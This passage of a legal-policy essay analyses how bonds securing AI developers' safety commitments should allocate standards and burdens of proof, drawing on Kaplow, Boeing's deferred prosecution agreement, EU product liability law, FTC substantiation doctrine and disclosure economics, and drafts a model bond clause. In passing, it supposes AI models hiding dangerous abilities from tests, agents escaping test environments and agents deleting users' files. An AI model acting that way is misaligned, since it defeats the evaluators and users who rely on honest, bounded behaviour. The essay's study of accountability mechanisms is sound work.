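The last row is close to the criminal standard, since federal judges in a survey that Kaplow cites put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90 percent on average. In the first row, the standard is so low that a claimant would win with evidence only slightly more likely under breach than under compliance, perhaps no better than a rumor. If the starting probability were 30 percent, the claimant would meet the 25 percent standard with no evidence at all. A bond with a low standard of proof therefore also needs a burden of production, which requires the claimant to present specific evidence before the adjudicator weighs any probabilities.

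The starting probability is hard to justify. An adjudicator has no good figures on how often AI developers break their safety commitments, and the developers that face accusations may not be typical. Two adjudicators could agree about the leaked message and still reach different results because one started at 10 percent and the other at 30.

A breach often has several parts, which also makes it harder to prove. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's reading of its framework would require a claimant to prove both that the model had long-range autonomy and that the safeguards were missing. Suppose an adjudicator puts each at 70 percent and treats them as independent. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the claimant loses even though each part is more likely than not. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

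Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argued that the preponderance standard is better understood as a ratio between probabilities than as a fixed threshold of 0.5. The adjudicator would compare the claimant's account with a rival one. In the example, the claimant's account has a probability of 49 percent and the account in which the model had the autonomy but the safeguards were in place has a probability of 21 percent, so the claimant wins. This suits disputes in which a developer has to commit to one version of events. But all the ways the developer might have complied add up to 51 percent, so an adjudicator using the ratio could find a breach when compliance was slightly more likely. The terms of a bond should specify whether the standard applies to each part of the claim or to the whole.

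### Deterrence and the chilling of good conduct

The formula treats developers' conduct as fixed and is meant to sort the guilty from the innocent with the least harm from mistakes. Kaplow objects that people change their conduct in response to the standard. A lower standard deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages some good ones because people fear a mistaken finding against them. Kaplow argues that choosing a standard requires knowing how much a change in it would raise the expected penalty for each kind of act, how many people would change their decisions as a result, and how much society would gain or lose when they did. These factors do not include the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

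A hypothetical $100 million bond illustrates the difference. Suppose a developer has a 50 percent chance of facing an adjudicator if it skips a promised test, and a 10 percent chance if it runs the test. The table shows how often the adjudicator is assumed to find against the developer in each case, and the resulting expected loss.

| | Developer that skips the test | Developer that runs the test |
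|---|---|---|
| At a 50% standard | Loses 40% of cases; expected loss $20 million | Loses 5% of cases; expected loss $0.5 million |
| At a 25% standard | Loses 70% of cases; expected loss $35 million | Loses 15% of cases; expected loss $1.5 million |

A developer could make $25 million by skipping the test and releasing its model early. Under the higher standard, skipping adds $19.5 million to its expected loss, so it would skip the test. Under the lower standard, skipping adds $33.5 million, so it would run the test. But a careful developer that valued the goodwill from posting a bond at $1 million would post one under the higher standard and refuse under the lower. The better standard depends on how many developers of each kind there are and how dangerous the untested model would be.

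Kaplow concludes that the best standard of proof could be far above or below 50 percent. It should be low when the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and when a low standard would discourage little good conduct. A higher standard could produce more wrongful findings in total, even though each innocent defendant would be less likely to be found liable. If the higher standard weakens deterrence, there will be more harmful acts and more investigations, and investigators may accuse more innocent people.

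The formula is more useful for decisions about the future. Kaplow explains that when a regulator decides whether to license a nuclear plant or approve a drug, it makes sense to weigh the probability of harm against the size of the harms and benefits. An adjudicator deciding whether a model may stay on the market while its developer finishes a test has a similar choice. The same ruling can also take away the developer's bond for skipping a test last June, but that penalty is different because its main value is its effect on later behavior.

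Kaplow's approach is hard to apply because nobody has measured how many AI developers would run a test, or refuse to post a bond, if the standard of proof changed. Kaplow acknowledges that practical recommendations would require evidence that is not readily available. The drafters of a bond could still use the formula to choose a provisional standard, then raise it if developers were likely to refuse the bond, or lower it if the promise covered a grave danger and compliance was easy to document.

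Another argument for keeping the ordinary standard concerns incentives. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, a comparison of legal systems, uses a model in which the common-law standard may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, though it does not minimize errors. The higher, less precise standard in continental Europe trades some of that incentive for fewer mistakes. But according to Kaplow, most earlier economic models of this kind consider only whether people take precautions, and the results change radically once people can also be discouraged from useful activities. That possibility matters here because a developer can decline to post a voluntary bond.

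### Should developers have to prove compliance from the start?

Environmental economists have proposed putting the whole burden of proof on the company that creates the risk. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings suggested that a company post a bond before starting an activity that might damage the environment. *Dealing With Uncertainty*, a summary of the idea, explains that the company would get part of its money back if it could show that the worst case is very unlikely. If the damage occurred, the bond would pay for restoration and compensate the people harmed. A quasi-judicial body would settle disputes over refunds.

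An assurance bond locks up a company's money until the company proves that it should get it back, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the company keeps its money until someone proves that it did wrong. Uncertainty therefore costs the bonded company money, which gives it a reason to pay for research or switch to a safer technology. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) saw bonds as a way to put two popular principles into practice. Critics had complained that the precautionary principle lacked legal content, and attempts to apply the polluter-pays principle had failed over how much polluters should pay and when.

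An AI developer could post a bond on similar terms and recover it by producing dated evaluation runs, safeguard settings and release approvals. Its task would be easier than the polluter's in one respect, because the bond would cover its conduct rather than damage. The developer would only have to show that it did what it promised, while the polluter has to show what effects its activity will have.

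*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) examines the proposal using research on employers that make workers post bonds against shirking. It focuses on moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions, all of which could affect AI bonds. Moral hazard can arise on either side, because a claimant that keeps the forfeited money has a reason to allege a breach and the developer has a reason to hide one. Liquidity is a problem for smaller companies. A $100 million bond could tie up a fifth of a year's revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Common-law courts may also refuse to enforce a contract term that works as a penalty.

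Experience with environmental bonds is fairly encouraging. James Boyd reviewed American rules that require potential polluters to show they can pay for future damage, and concluded that the rules needed improvement but had significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. This supports securing the money in advance. It is much weaker evidence for making companies prove their own compliance, because a rule can require a bond and still leave the regulator to prove a violation.

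Some writers on AI would ask developers to prove more than compliance. Under an *affirmative safety* approach, a developer must show that its model is acceptably safe before going ahead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach to encourage companies to respect limits on severe risks. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on testing AI models, defends it more fully and objects to treating a model as safe whenever outside evaluators fail to find a danger. It argues that the possible harm is far greater than the benefit of an earlier release, that the tests may miss dangerous abilities (especially if a model hides them), and that developers have more money, expertise and access than the evaluators. The essay compares affirmative safety with drug regulation, in which the manufacturer must produce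 the evidence before it can sell the drug.

The comparison works well for decisions about releasing a model, because Kaplow would base such decisions about the future on the probability and size of the harm. It is less helpful after an accusation of breach, because a developer can run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model, or skip a test and release a harmless one. If the developer had to prove its model was safe to recover its bond, it could lose the money without breaking any promise.

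The essay acknowledges that researchers don't yet have concrete answers about what evidence would show beyond a reasonable doubt that a model is safe, and argues that developers should have to come up with the tests. That may be reasonable when failure means a delayed release, but it is a poor basis for taking $100 million from a company, which would lose the money because the science is immature.

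### Objections to reversing the burden

A developer accused of skipping a test only has to show that the test happened, while the claimant has to prove that it didn't. The common objection that nobody can prove a negative is therefore no reason to spare the developer the burden of proof in such a case. Even when the developer's promise is a negative one, such as never turning off a filter, it may be able to prove compliance if the promise covers a definite system and period. A complete, reliable log of the filter's settings would be enough.

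The objection is right about open-ended negatives. No series of tests can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a better test might find it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If OpenAI's reading of the framework is correct, the burden of persuasion could decide the case. OpenAI would probably win if the claimant had to prove that the model had this ability, and probably lose if OpenAI had to disprove it. Making a developer disprove such an ability amounts to requiring the safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating. Parties who want that should write it into the promise.

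Another objection is that taking a company's bond looks like punishment, which normally requires stronger proof. The Supreme Court has used the preponderance standard in private civil cases unless "particularly important individual interests or rights" are at stake. A company's money seems unlikely to qualify for that exception, particularly if the company agreed to the terms. Kaplow also points out that even in criminal cases, higher stakes alone do not justify requiring stronger proof, because they make wrongful acquittals worse too.

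The worry about punishment has more force when the government brings the claim. Strong proof requirements make it harder for officials to use the law against their opponents, and Kaplow notes that this reason can apply to civil as well as criminal cases. An attorney general who could take a developer's bond on thin evidence might pursue a company for political reasons. The bond's terms could require a preponderance of the evidence for a basic forfeiture and clear and convincing evidence for an additional sum when the developer deliberately concealed the breach.

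The most serious objection to making developers prove compliance is that careful companies would make fewer promises. Kaplow observes that fear of mistaken liability can discourage people from making contracts that would benefit both sides. The danger is greater for AI safety because many promises are voluntary or come from documents the developers write themselves. A developer can respond by refusing to post a bond, or by replacing "we will finish this 400-task test" with "we will take a robust approach to testing."

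The size of this effect is uncertain and would vary with the promise. A developer that already keeps dated records of its tests could easily prove that it ran one. It might even prefer a precise promise, because it could show exactly when it had finished. It would have much more reason to drop a promise to detect deception by its models, since it might do the work carefully and still be unable to convince an adjudicator. Some of the promises lost this way would be valuable. A law that set a minimum list of commitments would limit the damage, but SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company.

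These objections are much weaker against a narrow reversal of the burden of proof than against a general one. It is reasonable to ask a developer to prove that it ran a named test, kept a named safeguard on, or obtained a named approval. The claimant should normally have to prove failures of judgment and disputed facts about what a model can do, unless the parties have agreed on a measurement that settles them.

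### Agreements that let one side declare a breach

Some agreements avoid the question by letting one party decide. In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in connection with its 737 MAX airliners, two of which had crashed. The department also signed a *deferred prosecution agreement*, which put the case on hold while Boeing met conditions such as maintaining a program to prevent and detect fraud and reporting on it at least every three months. The agreement gave the department's Fraud Section "sole discretion" to decide whether Boeing had broken the terms.

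The agreement did not specify a standard of proof for that decision or provide for a neutral adjudicator. The department had to give Boeing written notice before prosecuting, and Boeing then had 30 days to explain itself. But the notice came after the department had determined there was a breach, so Boeing's explanation could affect only whether the department prosecuted.

On May 14, 2024, the Department of Justice (2024) told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate compliance program. The two-page letter listed the relevant paragraphs but not the evidence. Boeing responded that it believed it had complied, according to Intelligize's *DOJ to Boeing*. None of the later rulings in the Department of Justice's official case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, resolved that disagreement. The court rejected a proposed plea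 agreement in December 2024, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, and the court dismissed the charge that November.

Boeing (2025) told investors that the new agreement set a total criminal penalty of $487.2 million, half of which it had paid in 2021. The other $243.6 million was therefore part of what Boeing agreed to pay to resolve a breach that the department had declared and Boeing had disputed.

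A government agency or a large customer could ask for similar power to declare a breach and claim an AI developer's bond. Enforcement would be quick, and the agency or customer wouldn't have to prove anything to an outsider. But the power would be more drastic than it was in Boeing's case. When the department declared a breach, it gained the right to prosecute, but it would still have had to prove a crime in court if Boeing had fought the charge. That would not have been difficult, because Boeing had admitted the underlying facts in 2021 and agreed not to contradict them. With a bond, the declaration could transfer the money immediately, possibly to the party that made it. It would be safer if the declaration only froze the bond, and an adjudicator had to confirm the breach before anyone received the money.

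The party with sole discretion to declare a breach can also overlook it or settle it cheaply. Families of people who died in the two crashes challenged both the 2021 agreement and the 2025 one. A federal appeals court ruled against them in March 2026. It held that Boeing's breach had made the challenge to the first agreement moot, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no jurisdiction to review the substance of the decision to dismiss the charge. In May, the court refused to rehear the case. People harmed by an AI model could be just as powerless if only a government agency or a customer could declare the developer in breach.

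## When should the developer have to show that it complied?

The drafters of a bond can split the burden of proof by using a presumption. The claimant first has to prove a particular fact, such as that a promised test was still unfinished the day before release, and the developer has to answer only after that.

How much the developer has to show depends on which burden the presumption shifts. If it shifts only the burden of production, the developer has to offer some evidence that it complied. The presumption then no longer applies, and the claimant still has to persuade the adjudicator. If the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer loses unless it convinces the adjudicator that it complied.

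In the dispute over the 400-task hacking test, the claimant proves that the contractor's screenshot of the unfinished test is genuine, and the manager testifies that the team finished it overnight. The adjudicator thinks there is exactly a 50 percent chance that the team finished the test. The claimant loses if only the burden of production moved to the developer, because 50 percent is not "more likely than not," but the developer loses if the burden of persuasion moved.

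An adjudicator who can't tell whether a breach occurred is in the same position as one who finds an exact tie, and this is common when the disputed fact is technical. Who bears the burden also matters more under a stricter standard of proof. If the side with the burden had to show a probability of at least 75 percent, the assignment of the burden would decide every case in which the probability of breach was between 25 and 75 percent.

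In US federal courts, a presumption shifts only the burden of production unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. Under California's Evidence Code, a presumption that merely helps to settle a case shifts the burden of production, but one that serves a wider public policy shifts the burden of persuasion. A bond's terms should specify which burden a presumption shifts, because a court might otherwise shift only the burden of production.

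### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union will soon apply presumptions like these to AI products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May changed the date from December 9.

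Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover its own losses from an attack like the one in July.

By default, Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The table shows what the claimant can prove instead.

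| What the claimant shows | What the court then presumes | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | A home assistant lacks a security feature that the law requires, and an intruder gets in |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | A delivery robot drives through a garden wall |
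| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | The assistant accepts commands from strangers, and someone remotely deletes the owner's photos |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | An AI agent deletes a family's files, and nobody can explain why |

The court also presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A claimant can ask for that evidence after presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible.

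The rule in the last row of the table covers technically complex products, and it applies only when the case is still too hard to prove after disclosure. In the example, the family's expert might read the agent's logs and find that it deleted the files after being told to back them up. That makes a defect likely, but the expert can't trace the mistake through the model's weights. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, cite machine learning as an example of complex technology. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove.

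The word "likely" will help claimants more in some countries than in others. Irish civil courts already ask whether a fact is more probable than not, so the word may add little there. German courts normally require something closer to certainty. A claimant who could show only a 60 percent probability of a defect would usually lose in Germany, but might now benefit from the presumption.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that the product met the safety rule, that the robot's owner had tampered with it, or that a hard drive failure destroyed the files. It can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult. The directive doesn't specify how strong the rebuttal must be, so that depends on national law. In Germany, a party generally has to prove the opposite to overturn a statutory presumption, which moves the burden of persuasion to that party.

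The manufacturer has to prove some defenses from the start. For example, it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't escape liability by proving that the defect appeared after release if software still under its control caused the defect.

The directive is a useful model for a bond, but it does not enforce safety frameworks. Nobody can bring a claim under it over a broken promise that caused no harm. Even after an injury, breaking a voluntary promise would not by itself trigger the presumption of a defect, because the promise is not a mandatory safety rule. The promise could still be relevant, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product.

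EU countries have been slow to put the directive into national law, which they must do by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, on October 8, and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In Austria, a consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

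A delay in implementing a directive can hurt claimants, because private parties normally cannot rely on it against each other until national law implements it. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws may also set different thresholds. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties," which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive generally bars countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so courts may have to decide whether the less demanding language is allowed. Finland also excludes the defense based on the state of scientific knowledge, an exclusion the directive does allow.

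### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which the victim alleges fault. According to an EUbusiness Q&A, it would have covered harm to companies as well as people, and any type of damage that national law compensates. Hugging Face might therefore have been able to use it.

The proposal relied mainly on a *presumption of causality*. The victim would have to prove that the defendant was at fault for breaching a duty of care, that the AI system's output caused the damage, and that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output. If a company failed to filter an AI agent's commands as the law required, and the agent wiped a customer's server, the customer would not have to trace how the missing filter led to that command.

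According to Baker McKenzie's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), the presumption applied to systems that EU law classes as high-risk only in certain circumstances, such as a failure to design the system to meet transparency requirements. The defendant could defeat it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence to prove causation. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation would be excessively difficult to prove.

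This would have been of limited help to an outsider who suspects a developer of breaking a safety commitment. The victim still had to prove the breach of duty, and the evidence for that is usually in the developer's private records. The court could presume the breach only if the defendant destroyed or failed to disclose evidence.

Some critics thought the proposal did too little for victims. In comments in a paper of the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, they called the system too complicated for the benefit it offered, since the presumption covered only part of the causal link. They also asked why victims of lower-risk systems should have less protection. In a redraft, the Council of the EU (2024) removed the distinction between high-risk and other systems, along with the "reasonably likely" condition.

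In its assessment *AI Liability*, the think tank cep supported the presumption and thought its conditions would prevent thoughtless claims. But it warned that defendants could find it very hard to prove that a claimant had adequate access to evidence. This objection is fair, because a company can show which documents it handed over but can't easily show that the claimant had the expertise to use them.

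The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The Hugging Face attack has revived the argument. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover AI development and testing. The Product Liability Directive could miss an accident during testing because it covers only products placed on the market or put into service in the EU. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

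### Safety claims without evidence

American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, established this *substantiation doctrine* in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision. Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn remedy Un-Burn anesthetized nerves in the skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but held that making such a claim without a reasonable basis is unfair.

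The FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation explains why the practice is also deceptive. An objective claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. If the company has none, it has misled its customers about its evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

Whether a company has a reasonable basis for a claim depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A company that mentions a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove," must have at least that evidence. If it makes a claim without a reasonable basis, later tests don't cure the violation, though the FTC may consider them when deciding whether to bring a case.

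The doctrine usefully requires the company to produce its evidence while leaving the burden of persuasion on the agency. In *FTC v. QT* (2006), a case about bracelets that supposedly relieved pain, a federal court held that the sellers had to establish what evidence they had relied on, and that the FTC then had to prove that evidence was inadequate.

The doctrine would work best in AI for statements about what a developer has done or what its model can do. If a company advertises that outside experts tested before release whether a model could help with biological weapons, it should have their results on the release date. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to need evidence. A promise about the future, such as "we will test every model," is also a poor fit, unless the company did not intend to keep it or lacked the means to.

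In February, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. Under the substantiation doctrine, the dispute would be about whether proxy tests and expert judgment were a reasonable basis for that statement, not whether the model had the ability. An adjudicator could decide this from OpenAI's files as they stood in February. The doctrine would push developers toward more careful claims, because "our proxy tests did not show long-range autonomy" would be easier to substantiate than "the model lacks long-range autonomy."

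A claimant could take this only so far. The FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which is harder for a technical report than for an advertisement. Private parties can't sue under the FTC Act. California law lets the Attorney General and local prosecutors demand the evidence behind factual advertising claims, but in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a state appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove a claim false. The four advocacy groups that sued AI companies in November would have to meet that burden if they alleged misleading advertising.

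A bond can give private claimants access to evidence, which the statutes don't. Its terms could require the developer to list the evidence for each published safety claim on the day it makes the claim, and to produce that evidence if someone challenges it.

### Inferring carelessness from an accident

Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. The doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), comes from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby. Barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless, and the defendant controlled the barrel. In California, the doctrine creates a presumption that shifts only the burden of producing evidence to the defendant.

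An AI agent's escape from a test environment is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. The developer controls the environment, but courts have little experience of how often agents escape from carefully sealed environments. If agents also escape from careful companies, an escape does little to prove carelessness. Even proof of negligence would not show that the developer broke a particular promise.

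But the developer couldn't win just by showing that its competitors take the same risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, even when common practice is worse. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the tug lacked a working radio receiver, although many tugs went without one. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force because courts judge negligence this way.

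### A model clause for a bond

A bond's drafters can combine these ideas by listing in advance the facts that require the developer to answer. The clause below is for a bond that covers both promises about conduct, such as running a test, and promises about what a released model can do.

1. **Complaint.** The claimant identifies the promise, files the evidence for one of the triggers in paragraph 2, and deposits $25,000. Public authorities pay no deposit. A claimant that relies on test results files every run it made or paid for.
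2. **Triggers.** The adjudicator presumes a breach if the claimant proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that:
   - (a) an outside tester, following the protocol attached to the bond, twice measured the released model at or above a promised limit;
   - (b) a genuine internal record shows that a promised test, safeguard or approval was incomplete within two days before release; or
   - (c) the model did something outside the developer's systems that a promised safeguard should have blocked.
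3. **Response.** The developer has 30 days to rebut the presumption. The adjudicator may extend this once, by 30 days, and may freeze the bond in the meantime.
4. **Rebuttal.** Under (a) and (b), the developer must show that it more likely than not complied. Under (c), it must produce evidence of compliance, and the claimant must then prove the breach. Evidence about conduct must include records from the time. Evidence about a model's abilities may include a new test by a neutral laboratory.
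5. **Failure to rebut.** The adjudicator finds a breach and orders the basic forfeiture. Any additional sum for deliberate concealment requires clear and convincing evidence from the claimant.

Trigger (b) shifts the burden of persuasion to the developer because the triggering fact is strong evidence of a breach, and a developer that complied can easily answer it. Suppose developers broke their promises in 20 of 100 disputes, and a record like the screenshot exists in 75 percent of the cases with a breach and 5 percent of the others. The record would appear in 15 cases with a breach and four without, so the presumption would be right about 79 percent of the time. The four developers that complied could rebut it with a completion record. A leaked message in which a manager proposes to skip a test is not on the list of triggers because it is much weaker evidence of a breach.

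Trigger (c) shifts only the burden of production to the developer, because an accident can happen even if every promised safeguard was on. The developer would have to produce its safeguard settings for the day of the accident. If those settings showed that the filter was running, the claimant would have to prove that something else was wrong.

### Testing the clause

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that succeeds in 12 or more of 15 simulated network attacks. After it releases a model, a university laboratory follows the protocol twice and gets scores of 12 and 13. That satisfies trigger (a), so the developer has to show that the model's score is more likely than not below the limit.

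The developer might reply that the laboratory was lucky. If the model's true success rate is 60 percent and each attempt is independent, it will succeed in nine of 15 attacks on average, but in 12 or more about 9 percent of the time. The chance of two such results in a row is about 0.8 percent. That is low for one laboratory, but if 20 laboratories each tried twice, the chance that at least one of them met the trigger by luck would be about 15 percent.

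A larger test can settle this. If a neutral laboratory runs each scenario 10 times, a model with a 60 percent success rate should succeed in about 90 of 150 attempts, and rarely in more than 102. The limit of 12 in 15 is equivalent to 120 in 150. A result near 90 would rebut the presumption, and a result near 130 would confirm the breach. The laboratory would have to test the released version, so the developer must keep it.

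The result also depends on what the developer promised. If it promised only to run the test and hold back any model that scored 12 or more, a dated record of its own score of nine would be enough to show that it complied. The university's scores would then be evidence that the model is more dangerous than the developer thought, but not that the developer broke its promise.

The case is harder when a tester gets 14 of 15 by giving the model better tools than the protocol allows. The clause then creates no presumption, because the parties never agreed on that measurement. But real attackers won't follow the protocol, so a developer could negotiate a weak one and keep its bond while selling a dangerous model. The protocol should at least let testers use any publicly available tools, up to a stated budget.

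Suppose a competitor wants to see how the developer tests for hacking ability. It files a complaint, attaching a few press articles and asserting that the developer "probably" skipped the test. None of the triggers applies, so the adjudicator dismisses the complaint and the developer hands over nothing.

Germany's national chamber of commerce, DIHK, has raised this worry about the Product Liability Directive, whose disclosure rule requires only a plausible claim. Its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) warned that companies would need elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing for evidence. The model clause requires stronger grounds before a company must respond, but it also depends on good records. A company without them could lose its bond over a genuine but misleading screenshot.

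A determined competitor could still meet a trigger, for example with a real screenshot from a disloyal contractor. The $25,000 deposit would cover the developer's reply in the earlier example, where a completion record and a sworn statement cost $10,000, but it wouldn't deter a company that values the test's contents at $5 million. The better protection is to send the records to a neutral expert, who tells the competitor only whether the test was finished.

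The clause fails in the opposite direction when a developer skips a test and leaves no outward sign. No claimant can then prove a trigger, so the developer never has to show that it complied. Random checks could cover some of these cases. Suppose a developer makes 20 promises and can prove with dated records that it kept them. Each year the adjudicator picks some of the promises at random and asks for the records, without waiting for a complaint. With four checks, a skipped test has a 20 percent chance of discovery, which is an expected loss of $20 million on a $100 million bond. Four checks would not deter a developer that could make $25 million by releasing early, but six would, because they raise the expected loss to $30 million.

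## What can be inferred when a developer withholds records?

Random checks work only if the developer hands over its records. Suppose the adjudicator asks for the log of the 400-task hacking test and the developer refuses. The log probably exists, and the adjudicator has to decide what to infer from the refusal. Economics has a well-known argument for inferring the worst about what the log contains, but it holds only under conditions that disputes with AI developers often don't meet.

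### Why silence can amount to a confession

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. They studied sellers who know more than their buyers and can prove what they know, but the reasoning also applies to a developer facing an adjudicator.

Suppose five developers each promised to run all 400 tasks, but they finished 400, 300, 200, 100 and 0. Each has a log that it can withhold but can't fake. A developer forfeits $100,000 for every unfinished task. If it doesn't show its log, the adjudicator assumes it finished the average number of tasks among the developers that withheld their logs.

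If no developer shows its log, the adjudicator assumes each completed 200 tasks, the average, and takes $20 million from each. The developer that finished the whole test therefore shows its log to save the $20 million. The average for the other four is then 150, which gives the developer that completed the next most tasks a reason to disclose too.

| Tasks finished by the developers still silent | What the adjudicator assumes about each | Who discloses next |
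|---|---|---|
| 400, 300, 200, 100, 0 | 200 | The developer that finished 400 |
| 300, 200, 100, 0 | 150 | The developer that finished 300 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 100 | The developer that finished 200 |
| 100, 0 | 50 | The developer that finished 100 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Developers that could foresee it would disclose at once, except the one that never started the test, which would have nothing to gain by disclosing. The adjudicator would learn every result without ordering anyone to produce a log.

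Similar reasoning applies to a developer that discloses only some of its records. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary customer would ask about the comparisons that aren't on the chart. If a developer promised five hacking tests and shows the logs of three, the adjudicator should likewise ask about the other two.

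### Why innocent developers sometimes stay silent

Unravelling requires the adjudicator to know that the log exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if a silent firm might have no evidence. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each of the five results, and a fault has left one in each pair without a usable log. The adjudicator can't tell which silent developers have no log and which are hiding one.

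The developers whose logs show 100 tasks or none can now withhold them and look the same as the five that have no logs. These seven finished an average of 157 tasks, so the adjudicator credits each of them with 157. A developer that can prove it finished 200 still discloses its log, but one that finished 100 does better by withholding it. The developer that ran the whole test but has no log is credited with only 157 tasks and forfeits about $24 million, even though it kept its promise.

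Unravelling can also stop because disclosure is expensive, for example when a log contains working attacks or trade secrets. Suppose that showing the log costs $12 million in the original example with five developers. The developers that finished 400 and 300 tasks still disclose. Disclosing would save the one that finished 200 only $10 million, so it stays silent and the adjudicator credits it with 100. If disclosure cost $30 million, nobody would disclose, and the adjudicator could not distinguish a developer that finished every task from one that never began.

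An adjudicator should therefore infer less from a developer's silence when more compliant developers would also be silent. Suppose again that developers broke their promises in 20 of 100 disputes, and that only compliant developers can have records that clear them.

| Compliant developers | Silent developers that complied | Silent developers in breach | Probability of breach after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
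| 90% have a clearing record, and all of those show it | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 40% have a clearing record, and all of those show it | 48 | 20 | 29% |
| 90% have a clearing record, but half of those withhold it for secrecy | 44 | 20 | 31% |

If *b* is the starting probability of breach and *s* is the share of compliant developers that would show a clearing record, the probability of breach after silence is:

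b / (b + (1 − b) × (1 − s))

If the starting probability of a violation is 20 percent, silence alone meets the preponderance standard only if more than 75 percent of compliant developers would have shown a record. For a 75 percent standard of proof, that share would have to be about 92 percent, so silence would fall slightly short even in the first row of the table.

Nobody has measured how often AI developers that kept their commitments would still refuse to release records. An adjudicator could check whether the developer kept similar logs for earlier releases and whether it has shown such logs to evaluators or customers. At least one example supports suspicion of withheld records. METR, an independent evaluator, thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public. But a single case is little evidence of how often a compliant company would refuse.

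The adjudicator can also make silence more informative by offering to keep the record secret. Suppose that, with this protection, only one in ten compliant developers that have a record that would clear them withheld it, instead of half. About 15 compliant developers would then be silent, along with the 20 in breach, and the probability that a silent developer is in breach would rise from 31 to 57 percent.

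A developer's silence can help decide a case when combined with other evidence, even if neither would be enough alone. In the earlier example, a leaked message proposing to skip part of a test raised the probability of breach to 43 percent. Suppose 40 percent of compliant developers with such a message could and would clear themselves. If the developer produces nothing, the probability rises to about 56 percent.

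### What arbitral tribunals may infer

The parties to a bond could send their disputes to arbitration. As Greenberg and Lautenschlager (2011) explain in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice*, arbitrators can't hold a party in contempt or have the police search its premises. They can draw an adverse inference or make the uncooperative party pay more of the costs, though a costs order does little for a claimant that has lost because it couldn't get the evidence.

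Arbitrators often take guidance from the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020). Under Article 9, the tribunal "may infer" that a document would be adverse to a party's interests if that party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce it after the tribunal has ordered it, or after the other side has requested it and the party has not objected in time. A parallel rule covers testimony and other evidence.

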